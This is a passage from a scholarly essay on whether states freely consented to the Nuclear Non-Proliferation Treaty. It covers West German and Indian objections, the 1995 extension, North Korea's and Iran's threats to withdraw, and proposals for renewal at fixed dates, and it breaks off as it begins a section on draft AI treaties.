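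Somalia, Haiti and Nepal, which New Left Review also mentions, could not have afforded a weapons programme. They gave up almost nothing in practice by promising not to have one, so their governments had little reason to examine the text closely. Ratifications by such states make up a good part of the treaty's large total, but they provide little evidence about whether a state with a real choice would find the terms fair.

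### West Germany and the pressure of an ally

West Germany had a real choice. In 1954 it had promised its allies not to produce nuclear weapons on its own soil, but that left open the possibility of sharing in a European force. *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany*, a paper American officials prepared for President Johnson in April 1967, attributes Bonn's objections to an unspoken reluctance to give up access to nuclear weapons forever while the Soviet Union still refused to let Germany reunify. According to the paper, the West Germans saw little benefit in the treaty but knew that the pressure to sign would be "tremendous". In public, the former chancellor Konrad Adenauer compared the draft to the Morgenthau Plan, a wartime American proposal to strip Germany of its industry, and Franz Josef Strauss, the finance minister, called it a new Versailles.

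Part of the pressure concerned West Germany's defence. Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* concludes from West Germany's history between 1954 and 1969 that a powerful protector's security guarantees may not be enough to persuade an ally to forgo nuclear weapons, and that the protector may also have to threaten to abandon it. Such guarantees are a common explanation for why allies go without these weapons.

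Whether such a threat is coercion on Wertheimer's test depends on what the United States threatened to do. The United States had promised in the North Atlantic Treaty to help defend West Germany, so a threat to break that promise would have been wrongful. But it had not promised to keep any particular number of troops there, and a threat to withdraw some of them looks more like a supplier's refusal to renew an expired contract. West German ministers might still have found little reassurance in this distinction, given the Soviet divisions across the border.

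West Germany also got a lot in return. American negotiators put several of its suggestions into the draft, and President Johnson joked that the Germans had practically written the treaty. After more than a year of dispute, the members of Euratom, the European nuclear agency, won the right to keep their own inspectors within the international system.

West Germany could also delay joining. The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* describes officials in Bonn who could not agree on conditions for joining and disagreed even more after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968. The following April, the cabinet postponed its decision again. Hughes (1969), in *FRG*, a State Department intelligence note, reported that domestic politics were beginning to outweigh the international pressure and that Bonn was very unlikely to sign before that year's election.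 He thought some politicians were using technical objections to "rationalize an opposition that is really based on nationalistic emotions". After the election, a new government under Willy Brandt, who wanted better relations with the Soviet bloc, signed the treaty in November 1969, and West Germany ratified it in 1975.

The introduction to a lecture by the historian Wolfgang Krieger calls West Germany's decision to sign the "voluntary acceptance" of second-class military status. That description is generous, since West Germany decided under its protector's threats, but it is more accurate than Strauss's comparison with Versailles. In 1919 Germany had days to accept terms it had hardly been able to change. Fifty years later, West Germany helped to write the treaty, put off signing for well over a year, and signed only after its voters had changed the government.

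South Korea joined the treaty both under pressure from an ally and to obtain technology. It signed in 1968 but did not ratify, and in the early 1970s President Park Chung-hee began a secret nuclear weapons programme. In 1974 India tested a device that used plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada. Canada, which was negotiating to sell South Korea a reactor, then insisted that it ratify first. The United States, which had troops there, also pressed for ratification. South Korea ratified in April 1975. Canada had no obligation to sell the reactor and had an obvious reason to want South Korea's commitment not to build nuclear weapons, so its demand was hard bargaining at most. South Korea's dependence on American troops is harder to assess, for the same reasons as West Germany's.

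A state's position sometimes changed because of an election rather than pressure. Australia's prime minister in 1968, John Gorton, did not want to give up the nuclear option for twenty-five years without knowing how the region would develop, and his atomic energy officials were confident that they could build a weapon at short notice. Australia signed in 1970 and ratified in January 1973, weeks after Gorton's party lost an election. Australia did consent, but it probably would not have ratified under Gorton.

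### India's refusal and the charge of "nuclear apartheid"

V. C. Trivedi, India's delegate in Geneva, objected early on to any permanent division of countries into nuclear powers, their allies and everyone else. In May 1967 he called this kind of division "apartheid", a term that has stuck. He said that civil nuclear powers could tolerate "a nuclear weapons apartheid, but not an atomic apartheid" that held back their economies.

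Trivedi used "civil nuclear powers" to mean countries like India and Brazil, which had nuclear industries but no bombs. People have since used the phrase to protest the five states' monopoly on nuclear weapons, but Trivedi said that monopoly was the one inequality his country could live with. He would not accept a ban on technology, including peaceful explosions, that the nuclear powers kept using.

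Hamidi explains that the phrase "nuclear apartheid" was effective because it linked two things newly independent countries had condemned at the Bandung conference of 1955, nuclear weapons and South African racism. An Indian commentator, Jain, wrote in *Russo-American Duopoly. Implications of Non-Proliferation* that the draft was deliberately discriminatory. He thought the superpowers wanted to keep new countries out while outspending Britain, France and China until they could no longer compete. Jaswant Singh, who soon became India's foreign minister, defended the country's 1998 nuclear tests in an essay called "Against Nuclear Apartheid".

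In private, India's leaders also talked about their neighbours. According to an American record, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi saw no alternative to keeping the option of a bomb, "with China at her back, and Pakistan lurking on the sidelines". American planners had considered offering India military aid and security guarantees to ease its fear of China, but India never got a guarantee it thought it could rely on. The historian George Perkovich gives less weight to external threats. *Just and Unjust Proliferation* (Bass 2020) reports Perkovich's conclusion that India built the bomb largely to repudiate colonialism, show what its scientists could do and win recognition as a major power.

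Hamidi concludes that the charge of nuclear apartheid is more about status and legitimacy than justice, and notes that India later sought recognition as a responsible nuclear power. That is a fair criticism of India's motives, but an unequal rule can be unfair even if the country objecting to it wants a bomb. Tannenwald writes in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that states with no interest in building nuclear weapons regularly make the same complaint.

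India's refusal shows that a state could stay out of the treaty, though at some disadvantage. The United States stopped nuclear trade with India for about three decades after its 1974 nuclear test, then resumed it in 2008 without requiring India to join. India could wait that long because it had its own scientists, uranium and a very large market. It is less clear what would have happened to a small state that held out alone, because few tried.

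India's refusal led to some of the others. American officials expected Pakistan to stay out if India did, and Argentina and Chile to stay out if Brazil did. So governments that refused were often reacting to their neighbours, as were many of those that joined.

### What the archives can establish

Archives can show that somebody made a threat, what officials thought would happen if they refused, and whether they could delay or change the treaty's text, and the West German papers are informative on all three. But archives cannot show whether a state was entitled to what it was threatened with losing, so they cannot settle whether the United States coerced West Germany.

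The surviving papers are also lopsided. The National Security Archive's editors say that their collection draws on a fairly narrow search of State Department files and mostly leaves out the White House and the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which led the negotiations. The agency wrote its own classified history of the Johnson years, but its historians did not use other agencies' archives. The contents page lists nine "problem countries": Australia, Brazil, West Germany, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Romania and Yugoslavia. Washington's files hold memos, telegrams and intelligence notes about governments that caused problems, but very little about those that signed without fuss, whether they were content, indifferent or afraid.

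We therefore know most about the states that had the most bargaining power. Much of what we know is also second-hand. The account of Gandhi's reasoning, for example, is American. Soviet pressure on Warsaw Pact governments is much harder to trace in these files. Romania argued in Geneva that limits on peaceful nuclear energy would infringe "the inalienable right of every people", which suggests that at least one Soviet ally had some freedom to object, but we can't safely assume that East Germany had the same freedom.

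Even so, the records are good enough to show that no single verdict on consent fits all the parties. West Germany bargained over the terms under pressure and got some of what it wanted. Zambia joined as its most dangerous neighbour was disarming, and Nepal gave up nothing it could have used. Ukraine joined in December 1994, after agreeing to send the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia. In exchange, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Ukraine's consent may have been as free as most, but it relied on a promise that Russia, one of the five nuclear-weapon states, broke in 2014.

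The privileged states also disagreed about the treaty. France and China rejected it for more than twenty years before joining in 1992, although it would have recognised both as nuclear-weapon states. New Left Review attributes their accession to their move towards the United States after the Cold War, and in China's case to its isolation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

### The extension of 1995

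When the treaty's twenty-five-year term ran out in 1995, the parties had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". The nuclear powers and most of their allies wanted an indefinite extension. Indonesia and ten other states proposed successive twenty-five-year periods, which would have kept the chance to bargain that the non-nuclear states had won in 1968.

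Supporters of indefinite extension began lobbying long before the conference opened in New York that April, and they also recruited new members. New Left Review says that "arm-twisting" by France, China, Canada and others brought in about a dozen states shortly before the conference, including Argentina, Chile and Myanmar. Canada then collected more than a hundred sponsors, already more than half of the parties, for a resolution to extend the treaty indefinitely.

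Delegates disagreed about whether the vote should be secret. Many non-aligned states wanted a secret ballot so that a government could vote against a powerful partner without being punished. Western states wanted an open ballot, partly so that governments would be accountable for their votes. The dispute is good evidence that some delegations felt pressure, but it does not show how many would have voted differently in private.

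They never had to settle it, because the conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala, assembled a package that nobody would block. One document strengthened the review conferences. Another set out principles and objectives, including a treaty to ban all nuclear tests by 1996, early talks on ending the production of bomb material, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons. Tannenwald says this document was the first to specify that the goal was to eliminate nuclear weapons, not just to negotiate in good faith.

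The last obstacle was the refusal of Egypt, Syria and several other Arab states to agree to a permanent treaty while Israel stayed outside it with a nuclear arsenal. The United States, Britain and Russia therefore sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction and urging every state in the region to join the treaty. According to Tannenwald, the Arab states would otherwise have insisted on a vote on the extension.

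On 11 May 1995 the conference adopted the package without a vote. The decision on extension declared that the treaty would continue indefinitely "as a majority exists" among the parties for this, though no ballot had been held to count that majority.

The states that sponsored Canada's resolution gave fresh consent in a fairly strong sense. They had lived under the treaty, some for twenty-five years, and backed a proposal to make it permanent. The lobbying casts doubt on some of that consent, but it is unlikely that more than a hundred governments, including Sweden, Japan and Australia, were all acting against their own judgement.

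The consent of the states that wanted fixed periods is much weaker. They knew they would lose a vote, so their silence shows only that they preferred a package with some promises to an open defeat. They had agreed in advance to let a majority decide, but accepting that procedure did not amount to consenting to this result.

Non-nuclear states agreed to make the treaty permanent in 1995 partly because of the promises made to them, although the extension was not legally conditional on those promises. Governments adopted a test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. Talks on bomb material have produced no treaty, and the Middle East has no nuclear-weapon-free zone. The non-nuclear states still consented to the extension, but they have a strong complaint, and there are no more renewals at which to press it. They gave up their best collective threat, which was that a majority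 could refuse to extend the treaty unless the five nuclear-weapon states did more.

Egeland (2017), in *The Road to Prohibition*, sees this as part of a pattern. He identifies three periods, including 1991 to 1999, when non-nuclear states lost patience and governments responded by adding new disarmament bodies and meetings. He argues that these gave the non-nuclear states recognition and a place to protest, but also helped preserve the inequality by calming each crisis.

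### Nye's defence of the inequality

Joseph Nye defended the NPT's two classes of states in "NPT: The Logic of Inequality", published in 1985 as the parties prepared for a review conference. He returned to the subject in a Taipei Times article (2005), which relies surprisingly little on the fact that nearly every state had joined.

Nye accepts that it would be best if nobody had invented the bomb. But if states in 1939 had known that Hitler was going to get one, he thinks they might have approved of Roosevelt's decision to build it first, instead of insisting on a bomb for everyone or for no one. Abolishing nuclear weapons now would be risky because some governments would cheat, and the successful cheats would probably be secretive dictatorships. He then asks what countries could accept if they considered everyone's interests impartially and paid attention to consequences. He thinks they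 could accept unequal possession on four conditions:

1. The states with nuclear weapons keep them only for self-defence.
2. They take special steps to make their use less likely.
3. They use them to help preserve the independence of all states, and not to expand their own power.
4. They reduce their arsenals as political conditions permit.

In 2005 he thought the NPT came close to meeting these conditions. He added that most states joined out of self-interest and prudence, because they would be less safe if more countries had the bomb. A new nuclear state also imposes risks on others, through accidents, theft or by prompting one neighbour after another to follow. The others may reject the risk and put pressure on the state creating it.

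This is an argument about what states would have reason to accept, and it would apply almost as well if half of them had never signed. If the argument is sound, India had a moral reason not to build a bomb even though it had refused the treaty, and Zambia has a grievance if the nuclear powers stop meeting the conditions, even though it joined. This reading fits Nye's later work, *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, in which he calls himself an "institutional consequentialist", someone who judges actions by their results but counts the long-term damage done by breaking useful rules and institutions. A signed treaty is one of those institutions, so signatures matter to him mainly because undermining them would be dangerous.

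Tannenwald agrees that an unequal rule can be justified if it has a principled basis, which for her is the bargain that most states give up nuclear weapons while the five nuclear-weapon states work towards giving up theirs. She reports that non-nuclear states now see a treaty meant to transform the world being used to manage the status quo. They point out that the international agency inspects them but no comparable body monitors disarmament, and that the Security Council enforces only their side of the bargain. The scholar William Walker, quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus, similarly describes the five states' possession of nuclear weapons as a "temporary trust". Such a trust is no longer justified if the five can extend it indefinitely.

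Nye's fourth condition is open to this objection. The five states largely decide for themselves when political conditions permit reductions, and those conditions depend in large part on their relations with one another. If one government modernises its missiles because its rival has done the same, both can sincerely say that the time is not right for reductions.

Scheinman (2021) disputes a different claim, that slow disarmament drives other countries to build the bomb. He argues that security was essential to the decision in every case, and that the nuclear powers' failure to disarm explains none of them. He may well be right, but this would not make the inequality fair, and a state that stays in the treaty despite the inequality has not thereby accepted it.

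Like Nye, Bass criticizes the charge of nuclear apartheid. He argues that if threatening to destroy cities is wrong, it does not become right because another country does it. Societies also have good reasons to restrict dangerous things, and if one person on a street buys a flamethrower, the neighbours do not all need one. A country might also be better off without nuclear weapons, in which case it has little reason to resent being denied them. But Bass thinks most of these arguments count against existing arsenals too. He would allow a state to hold strategic nuclear weapons only in extreme self-defence and only while it works to get rid of them, and he concludes that the present distribution of nuclear weapons cannot be justified.

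Nye's point about risk faces the same difficulty. If Zambians may object to a new nuclear state because its weapons could harm them, they may object to the American and Russian arsenals for the same reason. Those arsenals are far larger, and a war between the two countries could ruin harvests in southern Africa. Nye would answer that rapid disarmament might make war more likely, so for now Zambians are safer with the arsenals than without them. That prediction about nuclear strategy may be true, but Zambia's accession in 1991 is not evidence for or against it.

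## What protest and withdrawal show about continuing consent

Since 1995, when the parties made the NPT permanent, no state has had a scheduled chance to reject it. But states can still leave, which gives the treaty's defenders a second argument from consent. A government may have joined in 1970 under pressure from an ally, or without reading the text closely, but it has had more than fifty years to withdraw. On this view, a government that has stayed has accepted the terms again every year, including the unequal ones.

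Hume argued that a passenger who could leave a ship only by drowning does not consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard. This objection applies to the NPT only if leaving the treaty would be very bad for the state that left. There is little evidence on this, because only North Korea has ever announced that it was leaving.

### How a state leaves

Article X requires a withdrawing state to give three months' notice to every other party and to the Security Council. The notice must describe the extraordinary events, related to the treaty's subject, that have jeopardised the state's supreme interests. The state judges for itself whether the events are serious enough, and needs nobody's approval. Pretorius and Sauer (2022), in *When is it legitimate to abandon the NPT?*, cite the legal scholar Tom Coppen, who argues that the negotiators saw this clause as a way to press the nuclear powers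 to disarm.

Many treaties are harder to leave. Under the Vienna Convention, a party may leave a treaty as its text allows, or if all the other parties agree. If the text has no exit clause, a party generally cannot leave unless the drafters meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and even then it must give a year's notice. In 1997, North Korea announced that it was leaving the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause, and the UN replied that the covenant did not allow withdrawal.

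The Convention also lets parties respond to a material breach, meaning a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. The other parties can suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement. A single party can suspend its own duties if the breach radically changes every party's position. That rule was written partly with disarmament treaties in mind. Non-nuclear states could use these provisions to argue that the five have breached Article VI. As Pretorius and Sauer explain, the five would answer that they have far fewer warheads than they once had, and their critics would point to the new weapons they are building. No court has settled the dispute.

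A state that leaves the treaty remains responsible for any violations it committed as a member. Its inspection agreement with the IAEA normally ends when its membership does. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to take back nuclear equipment from a buyer that left.

### What leaving cost North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium, and early in 1993 the agency asked to inspect two more sites. On 12 March North Korea gave notice of withdrawal, citing American military exercises in South Korea and the agency's bias. The Security Council asked it to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. North Korea gained a lot from its threat to leave. In 1994 the United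 States promised it two reactors and yearly shipments of fuel oil in return for a freeze on its plutonium programme.

The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the oil shipments stopped. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty. It claimed that only one day remained of its earlier notice period, so the withdrawal would take effect the next day. According to Pretorius and Sauer, it also assured the Security Council that it would not build nuclear weapons. The other parties have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid, and the usual count of 191 parties still includes North Korea.

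The Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test. It then banned trade in heavy weapons and luxury goods with North Korea, and ordered the country to retract its withdrawal and return to the treaty. The Council tightened the sanctions after further tests, and by the end of 2017 it had banned most of North Korea's exports, including coal, textiles and seafood, and capped its oil imports.

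It is hard to say how much of this was a response to the withdrawal itself. The first sanctions came nearly four years later, after a nuclear test. When Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the Council condemned the tests but did not order economic sanctions. That comparison suggests the Council is harder on a state that leaves to build a bomb than on one that never joined. But North Korea had also broken the rules while it was a member, and it had fewer friends than Pakistan.

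Under Article X, a state can withdraw without anyone's approval, yet the Council issued a binding demand that a state undo its withdrawal. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto such a demand and so protect a friendly state that leaves.

### Iran's threat to leave

Iran has been a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance with its obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States soon joined the attack. Later that month Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency under a new law, but it did not leave the treaty.

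On 9 September 2026, after a second and larger war, the board voted to report Iran to the Security Council. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports a vote of 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, and lists Britain, France, Germany and the United States as the sponsors. All but Germany are nuclear-weapon states. Iran's foreign ministry replied that it had denied inspectors access only because of the attacks. That may explain the missing inspections, but the board had made its first finding before any attack.

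Later that month, PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported that lawmakers had submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board. Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026) quotes a lawmaker behind the proposal, who argued that after two rounds of attacks, membership brought Iran only harm. Another member of parliament, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, said Iran would not leave because senior officials had instructed against it. He warned that even debating withdrawal could do further harm, and thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon.

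Following his advice would mean breaking the treaty before leaving it, but the advice shows why the notice period is a problem for a threatened state. A government that gives notice honestly gives its enemies three months to attack before it can legally build anything, so it may be safer building in secret and announcing its withdrawal later. The notice period gives peaceful neighbours the warning they need, but it makes lawful withdrawal most dangerous for the states with the most reason to want it.

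Iranian officials have used the possibility of leaving the NPT as leverage in bargaining. Mohsen Rezaei, who heads the secretariat of the Supreme National Security Council, said in September that the decision would depend on Washington's behaviour (Xinhua, *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior*, 2026). He added that Iran still observed a religious ban on nuclear weapons issued by its late supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. By November he was saying that Iran could withdraw if the fighting resumed (Sputnik, *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume*, 2026).

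Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said on 23 November 2026 that the country was still a party and had not decided whether to withdraw, according to Sputnik's *伊朗外交部* (2026). The head of parliament's national security committee said that parliament could pass a withdrawal law quickly once the leadership had decided, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026).

In October Baghaei had described Iran as a member "for now" (Sputnik Iran, *بقائی*, 2026). A government that says this acknowledges its obligations without endorsing the terms. It may be staying because it fears another attack, hopes for a deal with Washington or takes Khamenei's ban seriously. Only the last reason looks much like renewed consent, and it would be consent to going without nuclear weapons, not to other countries having them.

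### Protest from within

A state can also stay in a treaty and object. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States tested sixty-seven nuclear weapons, sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because the others had not accepted the court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the court dismissed those three, finding that no dispute had existed between the parties when the Marshall Islands filed the cases.

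A much larger protest produced a new treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states adopted on 7 July 2017. It forbids all its parties to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and it has no privileged class. All the nuclear-armed states and most of their allies boycotted the negotiations. The United States, Britain and France declared that they would never join. Pretorius and Sauer report that in 2020 the United States pressed states that had joined to withdraw their support.

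The ban treaty entered into force in 2021. It now has 75 parties and 26 other signatories, according to allAfrica (2026). Its first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026 with a declaration condemning "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). The conference also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear weapons, but put off creating a trust fund for it, as Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) lists the absentees as the nine nuclear-armed states and allies under American nuclear protection, such as the NATO countries, Japan, South Korea and Australia.

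The ban treaty is the best available evidence of what many non-nuclear states accept. Seventy-five governments have joined it and promised not to have nuclear weapons, though no great power wanted them to join, so they probably accept that restraint freely. They also rejected, in the same binding text, any exemption for other states. Most of them remain in the NPT, but it would be strange to infer from this that they accept its exemption.

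The ban treaty is less informative about the states outside it. Dozens of governments voted for it in 2017 but have not ratified it. A vote carries little risk and ratification can annoy an ally, but some of these governments may be slow or have other priorities.

Protest may also have helped keep the inequality in place. According to Egeland, earlier waves of protest ended in new disarmament meetings that calmed the protesters. He notes that no warhead has ever been dismantled as a direct result of multilateral negotiations. He thinks the ban treaty may end this cycle because it rejects the hierarchy altogether instead of adding another forum within it.

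The large cuts that the United States and Russia had negotiated with each other may also explain the calm of the late 1990s. On either explanation, a quiet period is poor evidence of consent. If Egeland is right, governments stopped protesting because they had won some respect and a new set of meetings, but they still objected to the division itself.

The NPT's failed review conferences are a weaker sign of protest than they seem. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without agreement, and so did the 2026 conference, which closed on 22 May. Its president, Do Hung Viet, put forward four versions of a final document, but the parties could not agree on how to describe Iran's obligations. In *A Broken Bargain?*, published by the British think tank BASIC, Alexis Cudey argues that the failures have a common cause. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, New START, expired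 in February 2026, and every nuclear-armed state is modernising its arsenal, while the demands for restraint fall on other states. He thinks the NPT keeps its legal force in these conditions but loses political legitimacy.

That may be true, but these conferences work by consensus, so a few states can block agreement, and they have not usually been the weak ones. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected the text because of a proposed conference on the Middle East. In 2022 Russia alone blocked the final document over wording about a Ukrainian nuclear power station that its troops had occupied. Three failures in a row show that the parties are divided, but not that non-nuclear states have withdrawn their consent.

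### The case for walking out

Pretorius and Sauer think non-nuclear states would now be justified in leaving the NPT. They use the political theorist David Beetham's framework, in which power is legitimate if it follows the rules, if beliefs shared by both sides justify those rules, and if those subject to it express their consent through their actions. They argue that the treaty is failing on all three counts. The nuclear powers have not carried out the disarmament steps promised in 1995, 2000 and 2010, the parties no longer agree on what they signed up for, and the states that created the ban treaty have already partly withdrawn their consent.

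Pretorius and Sauer also borrow the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between voice, which means staying and complaining, and exit. Non-nuclear states have used voice for decades with little result. By staying, Pretorius and Sauer argue, these states also unintentionally lend legitimacy to the five nuclear powers' arsenals. They would have a large group of states leave the NPT together, rather than one at a time as North Korea did, and give the failure to disarm as the reason. All would have clean inspection records and belong to the ban treaty or to regional nuclear-free zones. The stigma of leaving would then fall on the nuclear powers, and the ban treaty could eventually replace the NPT.

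This argument and the one it opposes both treat staying as a kind of endorsement. The treaty's defenders conclude that members have no complaint, while Pretorius and Sauer conclude that members should leave. But governments can use a state's membership to justify their arsenals without that state's agreement, so the complicity that worries Pretorius and Sauer does not require consent.

Pretorius and Sauer report two main objections to withdrawal, both made by Sérgio Duarte, a Brazilian diplomat who presided over the 2005 review conference. States that left would give up Article VI, the only legal commitment to disarm that they can hold the five nuclear-weapon states to. Their departure might also lead others to leave, until the treaty collapsed and more countries built nuclear weapons. Pretorius and Sauer reply that Article VI has achieved little, that most of the departing states would keep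 their promises under the ban treaty, and that inspections could continue under a different agreement. They would blame the NPT's lost legitimacy, rather than the withdrawal, if some states did arm themselves.

The last reply is unconvincing because the states most likely to join a walkout are not the ones their neighbours fear. BASIC's article mentions Japan and South Korea among the countries that might develop the means to build a bomb, and neither belongs to the ban treaty. If the NPT collapsed, they would be released from their main promise, while the states that walked out would still be bound by the ban treaty. A government that gave up the bomb because its rivals had done the same might well change its mind if those rivals were no longer bound, whatever it thought of Article VI. Pretorius and Sauer accept that few governments officially support leaving.

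### A test of effective exit

Whether staying counts as renewed consent depends on what would happen to the state if it left. Pettit's point, that a right to leave means little if leaving does too much harm, can be turned into four conditions:

1. **Legal permission.** The state may leave without the other parties' approval.
2. **Affordable cost.** It can get through the change without depriving its people of anything essential, such as electricity or physical safety.
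3. **A tolerable position outside.** Once it has adjusted, it can live outside the treaty without serious danger or hardship.
4. **No penalty designed to trap.** The other parties do not impose losses on it in order to keep it in.

The fourth condition is the hardest to apply, because the ordinary disadvantages of being outside a treaty can be confused with a penalty for leaving it. One way to separate them is to compare a state that leaves with one that never joined. If suppliers refuse fuel to both, that is a disadvantage of being outside. If they refuse it only to the state that left, they may still have a reason other than its departure. A state that cheated before it left can be punished for cheating, and taking back a reactor sold on condition of membership is more like a refund than a punishment. Any extra loss not explained in these ways is a penalty for leaving.

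This test would apply to several proposals for discouraging withdrawal from the NPT. The United States has called for limiting nuclear supplies to states that leave, making them return earlier purchases, and imposing Security Council sanctions. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former IAEA official, has proposed inspections that a state could never end. Requiring a state to return purchases passes the test if it accepted that condition when it bought them. Automatic sanctions on a state that had kept every rule would fail it.

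| | North Korea after 2003 | Iran in late 2026 | A state with no reactors, in a nuclear-free zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal permission | Yes, but the Council later ordered it back | Yes | Yes |
| Affordable cost | Yes at first | Doubtful, since notice might bring an attack | Probably |
| Tolerable position outside | No, after the sanctions of 2016–17 | Doubtful, though it has been attacked as a member too | Probably |
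| No penalty designed to trap | Disputed | Disputed | Untested |

South Korea would be a harder case than any of these. It gets about a third of its electricity from reactors that run on imported fuel, and its alliance with the United States might not survive its withdrawal, so its membership is weak evidence that it accepts the terms. The state in the last column could leave much more easily, but it gives up very little by staying, and its government may not have thought about the treaty for years. We can most safely infer consent from staying when a state has both a real reason to leave and a bearable way to do it, and probably few states do.

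The five nuclear-weapon states have the same legal right to leave as everyone else, but they would still have their weapons if they left. The exit clause therefore gives them more bargaining power than it gives the others, just as the right to quit the old trade system gave the United States and the European Community more bargaining power than other members.

Even a state that passed the whole test could not use Article X to reject only the division into two classes. If it left, it would also lose its claim on its neighbours' promises. A government might stay only for those promises, and in that case its decision would not show whether it accepted the five's position.

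### What neighbours would lose

Those promises are also the best argument against making exit easy. In the earlier example of five small neighbours, the treaty was worth 9 to each of them because they could stop preparing for one another's bombs. If any of them could leave tomorrow without penalty, the others would have to continue some of those preparations, and the treaty might be worth only 6. Weak states could reasonably want to bind one another to a treaty even if no great power were involved.

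The ban treaty suggests that a strict exit clause is not in itself a sign of domination. Its exit clause resembles the NPT's but requires twelve months' notice instead of three, and a state in an armed conflict when the notice expires stays bound until the conflict ends. The nuclear powers had no part in drafting these terms. Governments protesting against an unequal treaty chose them for their own equal one, making it harder to leave than the NPT.

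However, much of what neighbours need is warning. A longer notice period, or continuing for some years to inspect any material a state had obtained as a member, would give them time to respond without ruining a state that left for good reasons. But longer notice would make things worse for a country in Iran's position, so the Security Council would have to give such a country some protection against attack during the notice period.

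Stronger barriers to withdrawal may be justified if neighbours need them for mutual assurance, but if those barriers make leaving unbearable, the treaty's defenders cannot treat the fact that nobody leaves as a sign of agreement. The treaty's legitimacy would then have to come from the original consent, the fairness of the terms or the members' control over how it is run. The need for assurance also does not explain why Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament. Zambia may want to be sure that its neighbours will not build a bomb, but that is no reason to let the five nuclear-weapon states keep theirs indefinitely.

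### Renewal at fixed dates

Periodic renewal would give members a recurring choice without requiring any of them to withdraw alone. Because all the members would decide at once, none would bear the stigma of going first. A government could vote against renewal without announcing that it wants a bomb, and its enemies would have less reason to attack it than if it withdrew alone.

If a treaty renews automatically unless someone objects, its renewal is little evidence of consent, because governments may have forgotten about it, as happened with some investment treaties. A vote to renew is better evidence, and a secret ballot would be better still, because a powerful state could not then punish individual governments for their votes.

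Renewal also gives weak states bargaining power only if their threat to refuse is credible. If the five neighbours refused and the treaty lapsed, they would be back in the arms race, which was worth 5 to each of them. The great power could safely ignore a threat that would hurt them so much to carry out. But suppose they had already promised one another, in a separate treaty with no privileged class, to do without nuclear weapons. They could then refuse to renew the unequal treaty and keep most of what they valued in it. The ban treaty could serve this purpose for its members, though not for states whose most feared neighbours have stayed outside it.

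Fixed terms have a serious drawback, which New START illustrates. The treaty ran for ten years and could be extended once, by up to five. When it expired in February 2026, relations between Washington and Moscow were too poor for them to agree on a successor, and for the first time since 1972 no treaty limited their strategic arsenals. A non-proliferation treaty that came up for renewal when relations were similarly poor might lapse even if most of its members wanted to keep it. Some members might also start preparing for its end as the date approached.

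Holding the vote several years before the term ran out would reduce this danger, because a refusal would leave time to negotiate. The parties could also vote only on the disputed terms and keep the promises between neighbours in force. A majority's decision would not amount to consent by the states it outvoted, so the treaty could let those states leave without penalty within a year of the vote. Their neighbours would have known the date for decades and could have prepared. If a state lost the vote, could leave without serious harm to itself and stayed anyway, its choice would be better evidence of continuing consent than any NPT member can give now.

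## What draft AI agreements would ask smaller states to accept

No state has yet had to decide whether to join, refuse or leave an AI treaty like the NPT. As of early December 2026, no binding agreement divides states into classes with different rights to develop advanced AI. Researchers have drafted full treaty texts, but no government has adopted one.

### What governments have signed

The presidents of the United States and China met in Washington in September 2026 but did not reach a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026). The two governments did agree to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026), and on a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Neither agreement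 limits what AI systems anyone may build.

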